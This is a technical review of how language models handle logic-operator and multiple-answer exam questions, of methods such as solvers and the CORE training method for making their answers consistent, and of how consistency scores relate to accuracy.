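| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 23.3% | 36 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 51.7% | 5.0% | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.7% | 16.7% | 56 |
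| Volunteers | 84.0% | 79.5% | 4.5 |

The paper's abstract gives falls of 31 to 56 per cent, but GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.6 each fell by less than 31 points.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models can judge the statements but cannot assemble a complete answer from their judgements. Accuracy was 31.2 per cent on items with one true option and 12.4 per cent on items with more than one. They report that in 58.3 per cent of responses the model stopped after finding one or two true options, although it had recognized others in its reasoning. They also annotated 408 failures, some with more than one cause, and found an error in turning judgements into a set of options in 367, a mistake about the logic in 86, and a problem with the written response in 9. They attribute the failures to training on single-answer questions, which would teach a model to stop at the first correct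 option.

### Why the falls are hard to interpret

The two columns of model scores come from different exam questions. A program chose each model's next question based on that model's earlier answers, up to about 60 of each kind, so different models also saw different questions. GLM-5's 38.3 per cent is 23 correct answers out of 60, with a standard error of about 6 points.

Adaptive tests normally deal with this by estimating ability on a common scale of difficulty. Liu and colleagues also used such a scale, but they calculated each question's difficulty from a model's reasoning on the original exam question, not from how often test-takers got the transformed version right. Their formula also assumes that a guesser gets one in six six-option transformed items right, or about 17 per cent. Qwen3.6-plus scored 5 per cent, below the lowest accuracy the formula allows.

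Six options have 63 possible non-empty sets, so a blind guess at the exact set succeeds 1.6 per cent of the time, which is far below one in six. A blind guess at one option out of four succeeds 25 per cent of the time. Even a model that judges each of six options correctly 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole set right only 26 per cent of the time, which is about what Claude Opus 4.6 scored.

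This does not explain every failure. A model that guessed which of the four statements was true, and then applied the operators correctly, would be right 25 per cent of the time, because a correct guess leads to the full set of correct answers. If LogiHard had used the same items in both forms, a model that chose one statement and reasoned correctly from it should have done at least as well on the transformed version as on the original. However, the general instructions did not specify that only one statement was true.

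The volunteers answered the same 30 questions in both forms, so their 4.5-point fall compares the two forms more fairly. But answering a question in one form may have helped them answer it in the other. Their score of 79.5 per cent is not directly comparable with the models' scores, which come from different questions.

Liu and colleagues also report that shuffling the options, or replacing the correct one with "none of the above", changed accuracy by less than 2.5 points. They take this as evidence that the logic causes the larger fall. But the altered questions still require a single answer, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the operators from the effect of having to select several options.

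Their test on MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, has a similar problem. They report that accuracy fell from 89.84 to 42.86 per cent using 128 questions, but no whole number of correct answers out of 128 gives 42.86 per cent, so the transformed score must come from a different number of questions.

The claim that the method resists memorization is also doubtful. Liu and colleagues argue that a model that has only memorized the original answer must guess, and that its chance of success is at most the number of true options divided by the number of options. With three true options out of six, this gives one half, which is the chance that a single randomly picked option is true. The chance of guessing the exact set is far lower. More importantly, a model that remembers that II is correct and understands "or" and "not" can work out every option without understanding the exam question.

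### Two answers from Claude Opus 4.6

Some of the answers counted as failures may be reasonable. One question asks which fact best challenges a scholar who doubts that smoking and drinking shorten life. The scholar's evidence is that ethnic groups who avoid both die younger. Statement II is that those groups also have a poor diet, and statement III is that smoking and drinking are major causes of the two deadliest cancers.

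Claude Opus 4.6 judged that II and III both challenge the scholar and that II does so most effectively, so it rejected the option "not III and not IV". The answer key counts that option as true because only II was the correct answer to the original question. Liu and colleagues present this as a typical failure to assemble the answer, but the model's choice follows from its judgement that III also challenges the scholar. The transformation turned "not the best answer" into "false", which causes the problem with best-answer questions described earlier.

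A different question, about five cars that are each banned from the road on one weekday, supports their interpretation better. The task is to identify what must be true. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that today is Thursday, which makes statement I true. It also wrote that "not III" and "not IV" were true, but its final answer included only the option "only I". The instructions had told it to select all correct options, so it should have included the other two. The phrase "definitely correct" in the exam question may have encouraged the omission.

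The overall figures do not fit together well either. The twelve models averaged about 25 per cent on transformed items, which is consistent with accuracies of 31.2 and 12.4 per cent only if about two thirds of the items had just one true option. Then only about a third of all responses could have left out further true options, not 58.3 per cent. The figures may cover different sets of responses, but the paper does not explain this.

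Liu and colleagues also report Expert-tier accuracy of 52.1 per cent for "only", 48.3 for "or", 41.7 for "not" and 33.4 for two negations joined by "and". All four figures are above the overall average even though Expert is the hardest tier, so they may be accuracy on single options rather than whole answers. Their order is consistent with the "neither" results, since "not III and not IV" means the same as "neither III nor IV".

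### Selecting several answers without operators

Models also have trouble selecting several answers even when there is no logic to apply. In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 questions, such as which topics a news story covers. Every question had at least two correct options, and the prompt stated this. The best model, o3, selected exactly the right set only 41.8 per cent of the time.

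Most models selected too few options. Llama 3.1 70B chose about one too few per question on average. Nearly 90 per cent of its selections were correct, but it found only 61 per cent of the correct options.

Xu and colleagues then changed the task for three models, which had averaged 33.0 per cent. Telling them how many options were correct raised the average to 54.0 per cent. Splitting each question into several single-answer questions raised it to 45.5 per cent, even though a model had to answer all of them correctly. Much of the difficulty is therefore in deciding how many options to select. Asking the models to examine the options one by one did not help.

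Non-experts had the same difficulty, choosing exactly the correct options on only 17.9 per cent of SATA-Bench questions and also tending to choose too few. This contradicts the LogiHard paper's claim, at least as a general one, that people do not share the models' trouble selecting multiple options. The SATA-Bench questions were often long and technical, which may explain much of the non-experts' poor performance.

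The SATA-Bench results offer a simpler explanation for LogiHard's drop in accuracy from 31.2 to 12.4 per cent when more than one option is true. They do not explain why accuracy was only 31.2 per cent with one true option, when the same models scored 52 to 74 per cent on the original items. The models may have had trouble with the operators, but the questions may also have been harder, or the models may have added extra options when told that several could be correct.

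LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA and LOGICAL-SATA avoid this confusion because each item has exactly one correct option and the prompt asks for one letter. They are better evidence that models have trouble with operators, but mostly for weaker models. LogiHard tested stronger models and shows that they often fail to give a complete set of true options. The size of the fall, the ranking of the models and the gap between models and people are much less certain. To isolate the effect of the operators, a tester could present each new option as a separate yes/no question and then ask for all the true ones together, using the same items both times.

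### Newer models

The newest models in LogiHard's results are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Later studies mostly test multiple selection rather than these operators, and they suggest that stronger models lose less accuracy when several choices are allowed. In *AbductionBench* (November 2026), a benchmark about choosing the best explanation, allowing more than one choice lowered accuracy by 9 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 4 to 7 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 28 points for the smallest model.

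Models do not always choose too few options, either. *TCMQA* (September 2026), a benchmark on traditional Chinese medicine, has 2,386 questions with several correct answers, 3.5 on average. The best model scored 79.5 per cent on single-answer questions and 55.0 per cent on those with several answers. Qwen2.5-14B selected 3.4 options on average, so its errors came mainly from choosing slightly wrong sets of options. The smaller Qwen3.5-2B selected only 1.8.

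In *MMDM*, a benchmark from November 2026, the best result on 523 questions with several correct options was 36.9 per cent. The five models compared by category did best at choosing tools, where each option is right or wrong on its own, and much worse where the options depend on each other. This suggests that logical connections make multiple selection harder, although the categories differ in other ways too.

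*HyperLogic* (May 2026), a Chinese logic benchmark, tested seven models that could run code. They correctly answered 55.6 per cent of the questions involving uncertainty or several answers, which were among the easier types. Accuracy was lowest, at 15.3 per cent, on questions that asked for a smallest set of rules that contradict each other.

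## Methods that make answers agree

A developer who wants consistent answers can change the questions, revise the answers afterwards or retrain the model. Changing the questions works even with hosted models such as Jev, while retraining requires access to the weights. None of these methods guarantees true answers, because changing the right answer can also remove a contradiction.

### Asking about each option separately

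When a prompt lists several options, each one can affect how the model scores the others. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option prevents this. For example, when a developer uses a model to label customer messages, the question about "lost card" contains only the message and that label, so adding "stolen card" to the list of labels doesn't change the question. If the model processes each question in isolation, the probability it gives "lost card" stays the same apart from noise, and so do the odds between any two of the original labels.

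Rajput and colleagues confirmed this on Jev. The typical shift was at most 0.02 nats, even with 128 options, whereas adding a single option to a list had shifted the odds by 0.20 to 0.52 nats. But Jev is less accurate when it sees the labels one at a time than when it chooses from the list. The average loss was 8.7 percentage points when tied options shared the credit. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3 per cent instead of 84.9. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of no more than about 2 points, so the remedy failed their test. Jev probably benefits from comparing labels, since two similar labels can both look acceptable when it sees them separately.

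Stable odds are only one part of coherence. The "yes" probabilities of mutually exclusive options need not sum to one, and because the model answers "X or Y" as a separate question, its probability may not equal the sum of those for X and Y. An error about one label also stays the same whatever other labels are on the list.

Noh and colleagues tried a compromise on the d3 models, listing all the options in the prompt and then asking about one of them. This lets the model compare the options but loses the guarantee. On the smallest model, accuracy rose from 60.8 to 61.3 per cent, and the partition violation, their name for the average total variation distance on merged and split questions, fell from 14.8 to 11.6 points. Sorting the options, or averaging over two orders, changed the partition violation by less than a point.

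A more direct remedy for merged options is for a program to ask only the original question and add up the probabilities of the options each merged option contains, which guarantees additivity. When Noh and colleagues did this, asking the original question with its options in three orders, the smallest model's accuracy rose to 63.6 per cent. The program must identify which original options a merged option contains. Their program did this for all 3,427 merged options, but only because each one listed its members in a known wording, so it could not have split up an option such as "left half".

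Adding up the probabilities also carries over any mistake in the model's answers to the original question. In the television item described earlier, the probabilities of the wrong options "1" and "3" sum to 0.94. That total is coherent, but it is further from the truth than the 0.43 that d3-lite gave "1 or 3" when asked directly.

### Choosing the best-supported answers

After a model has answered the questions, a program can look for the set of answers that has the most support from the model without breaking a rule. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 to "a magpie is a bird" and 0.30 to "a magpie has wings", and the rule is that every bird has wings. The table shows the sum of the model's probabilities for the answers in each combination.

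| Magpie is a bird | Magpie has wings | Total support | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.90 + 0.70 = 1.60 | no |
| yes | yes | 0.90 + 0.30 = 1.20 | yes |
| no | no | 0.10 + 0.70 = 0.80 | yes |
| no | yes | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 | yes |

The model's own answers have the most support but break the rule, so the program changes the answer about wings. This correction is right because the model was more confident that a magpie is a bird than that it has no wings. If its confidence that a magpie has wings had been only 0.05, answering "no" to both questions would have scored 1.05, against 0.95 for answering "yes" to both, and the program would have returned the answer that a magpie is not a bird.

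Many statements produce too many combinations of true and false to list, so programs use a weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability) solver, which searches for the combination with the greatest total weight. Nora Kassner and colleagues used one in BeliefBank (2021), which stored a model's answers about everyday facts and changed those that clashed with a given set of rules. ConCoRD, by Eric Mitchell and colleagues (2022), did not need rules written in advance. A second model predicted whether candidate answers entailed or contradicted each other, and its predictions served as weighted rules. ConCoRD is therefore easier to apply to new subjects, but a wrong prediction by the second model can remove a correct answer.

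### An integer program for compound options

Junias and Pacheco apply a similar search to two-part options such as "a marker and chalk". Their program splits each option into its parts and asks the model about each distinct part once, never about a whole option. The prompt labels two statements A and B, one that the part satisfies the question and one that it does not. The part's score comes from the first-token probabilities of the two letters, rescaled to sum to one.

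An integer linear program then gives each part and each option a value of 1 for true or 0 for false. If y₁ and y₂ are the values of the two parts and x is the value of the option, these inequalities make x follow the operator:

| Operator | Constraints |
|---|---|
| "And" | x ≤ y₁, x ≤ y₂, x ≥ y₁ + y₂ − 1 |
| "Or" | x ≥ y₁, x ≥ y₂, x ≤ y₁ + y₂ |
| "Neither" | x ≤ 1 − y₁, x ≤ 1 − y₂, x ≥ 1 − y₁ − y₂ |

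For "and", the first two inequalities make the option false if either part is false, and the third makes it true if both parts are true. One more constraint requires the values of the four options to sum to 1, because exactly one option is correct. Among the assignments that satisfy all this, the solver picks the one with the largest value of

the sum over all parts of s·y + (1 − s)(1 − y)

where s is the part's score.

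Suppose the question is what to use to write on a whiteboard, and the model gives 0.95 to a marker, 0.90 to a dry-erase pen, 0.60 to chalk and 0.10 to a paintbrush. Taken at face value, the scores make three parts true, which would make both "marker and chalk" and "marker and pen" correct. Only four assignments leave exactly one correct option:

| Option | Parts that are true | Total |
|---|---|---|
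| Marker and chalk | marker, chalk | 0.95 + 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.90 = 2.55 |
| Marker and pen | marker, pen | 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.40 + 0.90 = 3.15 |
| Chalk and paintbrush | chalk, paintbrush | 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.85 |
| Pen and paintbrush | pen, paintbrush | 0.05 + 0.90 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 1.45 |

The solver chooses "marker and pen", overruling the model's judgement, which weakly favoured chalk. Requiring exactly one correct option adds information that the separate judgements lacked. In more than half of the real items, applying the operators to the raw judgements gave either no correct option or several. The same requirement would force an error on a question with two correct options or none.

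With Llama-3.1-8B, asking the question directly gave a macro-F1 of at most 48.3 on the human-checked part of LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA and 47.6 on LOGICAL-SATA. The full method raised these to 77.0 and 75.6. Most of the improvement came from asking about the parts separately. Multiplying the scores of the parts as if they were independent, without a solver, already gave 72.2 and 69.7. Adding the solver raised these to 75.8 and 72.2, mainly by improving results on "or" questions.

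The rest came from calibration, which adjusts the scores using correct answers from 2,400 training questions. The adjustment accounts for how each part's score compares with the others in the same question. It helped most on questions that mix operators, where a general bias towards "yes" favours "and" and "or" options over "neither" options. When all four options use the same operator, this bias mostly cancels out. Direct prompting had no comparable access to correct answers, but the uncalibrated results show that this explains only a small part of the gap.

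Using the solver is not always better than asking the model directly. On the "and" items of LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA, Llama-3.3-70B scored 84.3 when it reasoned in writing and 78.3 with the solver.

The solver can also turn one bad judgement into a consistent wrong answer. For "What could have a hot handle?", the model gave 0.98 to a cast iron skillet and to a metal saucepan, 0.92 to a plastic container and 0.64 to a baking tray. The correct option was "cast iron skillet and baking tray", but "metal saucepan and plastic container" also looked correct. Rejecting the baking tray lost less support than rejecting the plastic container would have, so the solver chose the saucepan and the plastic container. When Junias and Pacheco gave the solver the true status of every part, it made no errors, so the remaining mistakes come from the model's judgements.

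### Repairing contradictions between several answers

Two methods from 2026 deal with questions about a shared set of premises, where each statement is true, false or undecided. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) have the model translate each new answer into formal logic, and a solver checks it against the premises and all earlier answers. If the solver finds a contradiction, it returns a group of answers that cannot all be true, and the model gets two attempts to revise them. If both fail, the program records the latest answer as "unknown".

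The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1. The time is relative to answering directly.

| Method | Accuracy | Sets without a contradiction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Majority vote over 20 answers | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Contradictory answers changed to "unknown" | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

Majority voting was slightly more accurate than repair but left many more contradictions, which is expected because it treats each question separately.

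These figures may be unreliable. A second table in the paper lists DeepSeek-R1's starting accuracy as 68 per cent instead of 80, with no explanation for the difference. The same table shows that changing contradictory answers to "unknown" made 30 per cent of the sets consistent. With about five questions per set, this should have raised the share of "unknown" answers by about 6 points, but the reported rise is 1 point.

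The benchmark also suits the method unusually well because it includes the premises in formal logic. Given the question in formal logic too, a solver could find the correct label without a language model by checking whether the statement and its negation are each compatible with the premises.

When the solver checks answers together with the premises, a correct answer never causes a conflict unless the translation is wrong, because a statement that follows from the premises can't contradict anything compatible with them. A wrong answer can still pass if the model's other answers agree with it. For example, if the premises allow a meeting on either Monday or Tuesday, a model may claim that they prove Monday and then answer every later question on that basis. The solver finds no contradiction, although the correct label was "unknown".

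The other method needs no solver. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, ask the model about a statement and its negation, whose labels must be opposite or both "unknown". What happens next depends on the answers:

- If one is true and the other false, the program accepts them.
- If either is "unknown", the program asks about that statement again, using a prompt that treats "unknown" as a last resort. If only one remains "unknown", it takes the opposite of the other label.
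- If both remain "unknown", it asks whether the premises prove each statement, and decides only if exactly one answer is "yes".
- If both are true or both are false, it asks the model to choose between the two consistent readings.

The method raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on 204 problems written in formal logic from 63.7 to 68.1 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 42.2 to 49.0. It changed 34 of Claude's answers, for a net gain of 14 correct answers. Claude had plenty of room to improve, because the prompts did not allow written reasoning and it had at first answered "unknown" to three quarters of the problems.

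The method pushes the model towards definite answers, which is a separate aim from consistency, since two "unknown" labels already agree. Of the 69 problems whose correct label was "unknown", the number to which Claude wrongly gave a definite answer rose from 13 to 21, while the number for GPT-5.2 stayed at 8. Each problem took between four and five requests on average. Huang and colleagues did not compare the method with a majority vote over the same number of requests, so some of the gain may come from asking more often.

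### Training towards one shared distribution

Noh and colleagues change the model itself with a method called CORE. They ask each training item in two orders and in two random variants, such as a merge or a dropped option, and train all the answers towards a single target distribution. The target is a weighted average:

target = 0.3 × smoothed label + 0.7 × original model's probability

The smoothed label gives nearly all its probability to the correct option and a little to each of the others. With four options, the correct one gets 0.9625 and each of the others gets 0.0125. The table shows the formula applied to the earlier probabilities for the Madagascar question.

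| Option | Smoothed label | Original model | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.039 |
| Indian | 0.9625 | 0.80 | 0.849 |
| Pacific | 0.0125 | 0.10 | 0.074 |
| Arctic | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.039 |

The target for "Indian or Pacific" is the sum of the targets for "Indian" and "Pacific", about 0.92. If the model matched the target on the original question and on every merge, its answers to those questions would satisfy additivity exactly.

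For each question, the program samples 16 answers using the model's current probabilities and gives each one the reward

ln(target probability / model's probability)

If the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to the merged option and 0.20 to each of the other two, the reward is ln(0.92/0.60), or about +0.43, for the merged option and ln(0.039/0.20), or about −1.64, for Atlantic and Arctic. Training therefore raises the probability of the merged option and lowers the probabilities of the other two. The average reward is about −0.40. It cannot exceed zero, and it reaches zero only when the model's probabilities match the target.

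Dividing by the model's own probability is essential. In a pilot, Noh and colleagues rewarded the logarithm of the target alone, which a model maximizes by putting all its probability on the most probable option. The model then gave merged options without the correct answer about four to five times the sum of their members' probabilities, an error in the opposite direction. The sampling matters less, because training directly on the target distribution worked just as well.

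The table compares CORE with other training methods on d3-lite. Overall accuracy includes the merged and other derived questions.

| Training | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, original questions | Partition violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 59.6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.6% | 67.1% | 19.3 |
| LLM-as-Jev | 66.8% | 66.9% | 14.4 |
| LLM-as-Jev, also on derived questions | 69.0% | 66.9% | 9.4 |
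| CORE without labels | 64.3% | 61.1% | 5.5 |
| CORE | 67.1% | 64.6% | 5.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers raised accuracy by almost 6 points but made the model less coherent. It increases the model's confidence on each question separately and does not connect a merged option with the options it combines. When the fine-tuned model does not choose the merged option, it gives that option almost no probability.

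LLM-as-Jev adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. It nearly matched CORE's overall accuracy but left the violation almost unchanged, because the original model was already incoherent. Two other methods rewarded the model for choosing the same answer when the options were reordered, and both slightly increased the violation. Choosing the same option each time does not constrain how much probability a merged option gets.

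Part of CORE's advantage comes from the derived questions rather than the shared target. Training LLM-as-Jev on the same questions reduced its violation to 9.4 and made it more accurate than CORE. CORE also scored 2.3 points below LLM-as-Jev on the original questions, which is a drawback if users never see merged options. Raising the label weight from 0.3 to 0.5 recovered 1.7 points on those questions and increased the violation only to 6.4.

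CORE reduced the violation at all five model sizes, to between 4.1 and 5.8 points. Order sensitivity accounts for about 2.4 of the 5.8 points that remained for the smallest model. The improvement largely carried over to new wordings such as "either X or Y" (a violation of 6.7), but less well when a slash was used (11.7). When Noh and colleagues trained the model on a different dataset, the violation fell only to 8.3 and accuracy hardly improved. They also chose CORE's settings using the evaluation items, so the results may somewhat overstate its benefit.

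CORE can make a wrong answer more consistent. On the television item, the trained model still gave the wrong answer, "1", a probability of 0.93, and it now gave "1 or 3" 0.94. Training also introduced some new contradictions. On a question about a value on a chart, the trained model gave "1.0 or 0.002" a probability of 0.72, although the two options totaled only 0.16 in the original list. Training reduced the number of pair merges that were off by more than 10 points from 1,013 to 305 out of 2,100. Nearly all of these were too low before training, but almost half were too high afterward.

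### Requirements and costs

| Method | Requirements | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no question per option | A list of the options | One question per option, and lower accuracy on Jev |
| Adding up original answers | Merged options whose members the program can identify | One to three requests |
| Integer program | Options that split into parts, token probabilities, one correct option, labels for calibration | 5.6 requests on average |
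| Contradiction repair | Premises and answers in formal logic | About 1.4 to 1.6 times the time |
| Consistency-guided decoding | A clear negation of each statement | 4.4 to 4.9 requests on average |
| CORE | Access to the weights, training items, preferably with labels | 29 minutes of training on one consumer graphics card for d3-lite, nothing extra in use |

When a hosted model's merged options list their members, adding up the original answers is probably the best choice, because it guarantees additivity and needs no training. CORE is more useful when users or other programs write the options and the original list is unavailable. The two methods also work together. Adding up the trained d3-lite model's answers over three orders removed the remaining violation wherever the program could identify the members, and raised accuracy from 67.1 to 67.7 per cent.

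## Whether a consistency score measures more than accuracy

Consistent answers can all be wrong, but a very accurate model cannot contradict itself often, so the two measures overlap. The extent of the overlap follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions about statements and their negations, and 10 per cent of its answers to each kind are wrong. Two right answers to a pair are consistent, and so are two wrong ones, because "no" to a true statement fits with "yes" to its negation. Only a pair with exactly one wrong answer is contradictory. The contradiction rate is therefore

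e₁ + e₂ − 2b

where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates on statements and negations, and b is the share of pairs with both answers wrong. The table shows four models with the same accuracy.

| Contradictory pairs | Both answers right | Both answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 5% | 87.5% | 7.5% |
| 18% | 81% | 1% |
| 20% | 80% | 0% |

Independent errors would give a contradiction rate of 18 per cent. The model with a rate of only 5 per cent answers both questions wrongly in 7.5 per cent of pairs, so three quarters of its wrong answers cause no contradiction. At a fixed accuracy, a low contradiction rate means that the errors are systematic.

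When accuracy varies, the contradiction rate mostly follows it. With independent errors at rate e, it is 2e(1 − e), or 32 per cent for a model that is wrong 20 per cent of the time and 2 per cent for one that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The second model has a far better consistency score, although it connects the two questions no better than the first. Researchers who compare the errors of vision models with those of people have the same problem, and *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) notes that the raw overlap mostly restates accuracy. The usual remedy, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) applied to such comparisons, is Cohen's kappa. For a statement and its negation, it reduces to

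κ = 1 − observed contradictions / contradictions expected from the error rates

The model with 5 per cent contradictions has a kappa of 1 − 5/18, or 0.72, and the model with independent errors has a kappa of zero. A model that always answers "yes" contradicts itself on every pair and gets half its answers wrong, so its kappa is −1.

A positive kappa does not prove that a model connects the two questions. Suppose it answers both questions correctly in 80 per cent of the pairs and guesses each answer separately in the rest. Half of the guesses are wrong and half of the guessed pairs contradict each other, so the error rate and the contradiction rate are both 10 per cent, and kappa is 0.44. The errors fall in the same pairs only because some facts are harder for the model than others.

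Kappa has other limits. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that it is undefined when there are no errors and that its range depends on the gap between the two error rates. If a model is wrong on 10 per cent of statements and 30 per cent of negations, at least 20 per cent of pairs must be contradictory. Independent errors would make 34 per cent contradictory, so kappa cannot exceed 0.41. The correction also requires the error rates, and therefore an answer key, whereas the main advantage of a consistency check is that it doesn't need one.

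### Finding errors without a key

Without an answer key, a tester can still establish a minimum number of errors, because each contradictory pair contains at least one wrong answer. In the test by Li and colleagues, 200 of the 480 pairs that Qwen answered under the first-token readout were contradictory, so at least 200 of those 960 answers were wrong. Jev's 32 contradictory pairs contain at least 32 errors, but the other 448 pairs could contain more.

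*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) first set out this argument for systems whose answers people cannot judge. It extended metamorphic testing, in which software testers check relations between a program's outputs instead of checking each output. If a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50 per cent chance of getting through the group stage. A lower figure can be identified as a mistake before the tournament is played. Fluri and colleagues prefer rules without exceptions, so that every violation is a real error, and accept that such rules will miss many errors.

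Their clearest example is Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any person. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling rights does not change who is winning. Yet across 200,000 such positions, it changed Leela's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, by more than 0.05 in 20 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. In one position from a master game, Leela's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68 per cent to zero after Black played the move Leela had recommended. Even a novice can see that at least one of those estimates is wrong. Giving the engine eight times as much search made it play better and cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, but did not eliminate them.

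Finding a contradiction is easier than repairing it. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) warns that simply adjusting two conflicting forecasts until they are consistent can make one more accurate and the other less accurate. It proposes examining the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast.

### Models with equal accuracy

Consistency checks can add information to accuracy scores because models with the same accuracy can differ in consistency. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) puts medical exam questions into seven forms: the original, five with altered lists of options, and an open question with no options. It measures ReAcc, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all seven forms, and ReCon, the share on which it gives the same answer in all seven, right or wrong.

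| Model | Accuracy, averaged over forms | ReAcc | ReCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% | 50.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.0% | 43.4% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 35.8% | 39.8% |

The first two models have almost the same accuracy, but their ReCon scores differ by 10 points. The last two models show roughly the same pattern. The first comparison is not entirely even, because Gemini ran with a lower reasoning effort than GPT-OSS. Random variation cannot explain the difference between the last two, because only GPT-OSS-20B sampled its answers at random, which should have made it less consistent than Llama rather than more.

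Other comparisons of "equally accurate" models measure accuracy only on the original questions. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions and reformulated each four times, for example by adding a double negative. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 both got 98.9 per cent of the original questions right, but the mini model's "family consistency" was 60.3 per cent and GPT-5.4's was 86.6 per cent. That score is the share of questions answered correctly in all five forms, so it is a measure of accuracy. If all five forms were as easy as the original and errors were independent, both models would score about 95 per cent. The mini model's low score therefore comes mainly from its lower accuracy on the reformulated questions.

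### Consistent errors

A model that makes the same mistake every time passes the consistency checks. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave finance questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They then asked each question again in groups of three variants. Each group changed one feature, such as the order of the options or the language. The table shows how many of the original answers each model kept or changed when given the variants.

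| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent across variants | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Sixty per cent of the errors were consistent, and in 78 per cent of these the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. A program that accepted only consistent answers would reduce the error rate from 8.7 to 5.8 per cent but still accept most of the errors. However, 60 per cent is lower than it would be if consistency had no connection with correctness. In that case about 90 per cent of the errors would have been consistent, because 90 per cent of all answers were.

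Most of these variants test whether a model keeps its answer when a question is reworded, not whether its answers to different questions are logically compatible. The negated questions are an exception, because negation changes the correct answer. A model that gives the same answer to a question and its negation contradicts itself, but it is consistent by Zhang and colleagues' definition.

Checking answers against a second model would miss many of the consistent errors. The two models shared 159 of them, compared with about 45 expected if their mistakes were independent. Hard questions probably explain part of the overlap, and wrong answer keys could explain some of it too.

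No statistic computed from the answers alone can solve this problem. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) used four systems to look for conditions on loans in companies' annual reports. If all four give the same wrong answer about a report, their outputs are the same as they would be if that answer were right. A statistical model fitted to the outputs counted such shared errors as correct and rated all four systems as highly accurate.

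More consistent models can even make more mistakes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models by having them produce something and then judge or use it. In one test, a model rewrote a question so that "none of the above" became correct, then tried to answer it. The paper also measured how often each model repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjustment for accuracy on medical exam questions. A 0.1 higher consistency score was associated with about 12 per cent higher odds of a mistake.

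This result comes from comparing only ten models. Within a single model, consistency did not predict which topics would produce mistakes. The association was also much weaker when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one test, in which a model writes an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. A tendency to say "yes" might be part of the cause, because a model that approves everything it reads will also approve its own flawed answers.

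### Passing or failing for the wrong reason

Extreme confidence can hide violations, as the constant answer of 0.5 did earlier. Matta and colleagues found that a Qwen model's stated confidences were nearly all close to 1, so it seldom gave an easier question less confidence than a harder one and violated monotonicity on only 4.9 per cent of questions. When they instead estimated confidence from 16 sampled answers, the rate was 31 per cent. The stated confidences did fail a different check, because the sum of the confidences for different answers to one question exceeded 1 by about 5 on average.

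A model can also fail because the new form of a question is unfamiliar. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Self-Consistency Challenges in Multi-Choice Question Formats*, replaced the option letters A to D with emoji. The accuracy of Qwen-7B on a Chinese benchmark fell from 59.9 to 24.3 per cent, about the level of guessing, although the questions and answers were the same. Shuffling the options lowered it only to 56.8 per cent.

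Gu and Chen's hardest questions have a similar problem. One puts three negations in a row before the statement that cats are mammals. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 got all five forms right on only half of the families built around nested negations like this. With high reasoning effort, this rose to 94 per cent, but its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92 to 20 per cent, because 119 of its answers were "cannot be determined" and were marked wrong. That answer may be defensible if any of these questions depend on inferring "some A are B" from "all A are B", because modern logic does not allow the inference when there might be no A.

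Some failures occur because the expected relation between the questions does not hold. One of the forms in *ReMedQA* replaces the correct option with "none of the provided options". If the question asks for the best treatment, the second-best treatment becomes the best of those left, so a model can reasonably choose it. This form caused the largest drop in accuracy. GPT-5-mini scored 64 per cent on it and between 81 and 91 per cent on the other six forms. Its ReAcc was 58 per cent and could not have been above 64, however consistent the model was on the other forms.

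### How closely the two measures track each other

Across models, the relationship between accuracy and consistency depends on how accurate the models are. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 between the two. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the correlation was 0.79 for models with more than 15 billion parameters but −0.51 for smaller ones.

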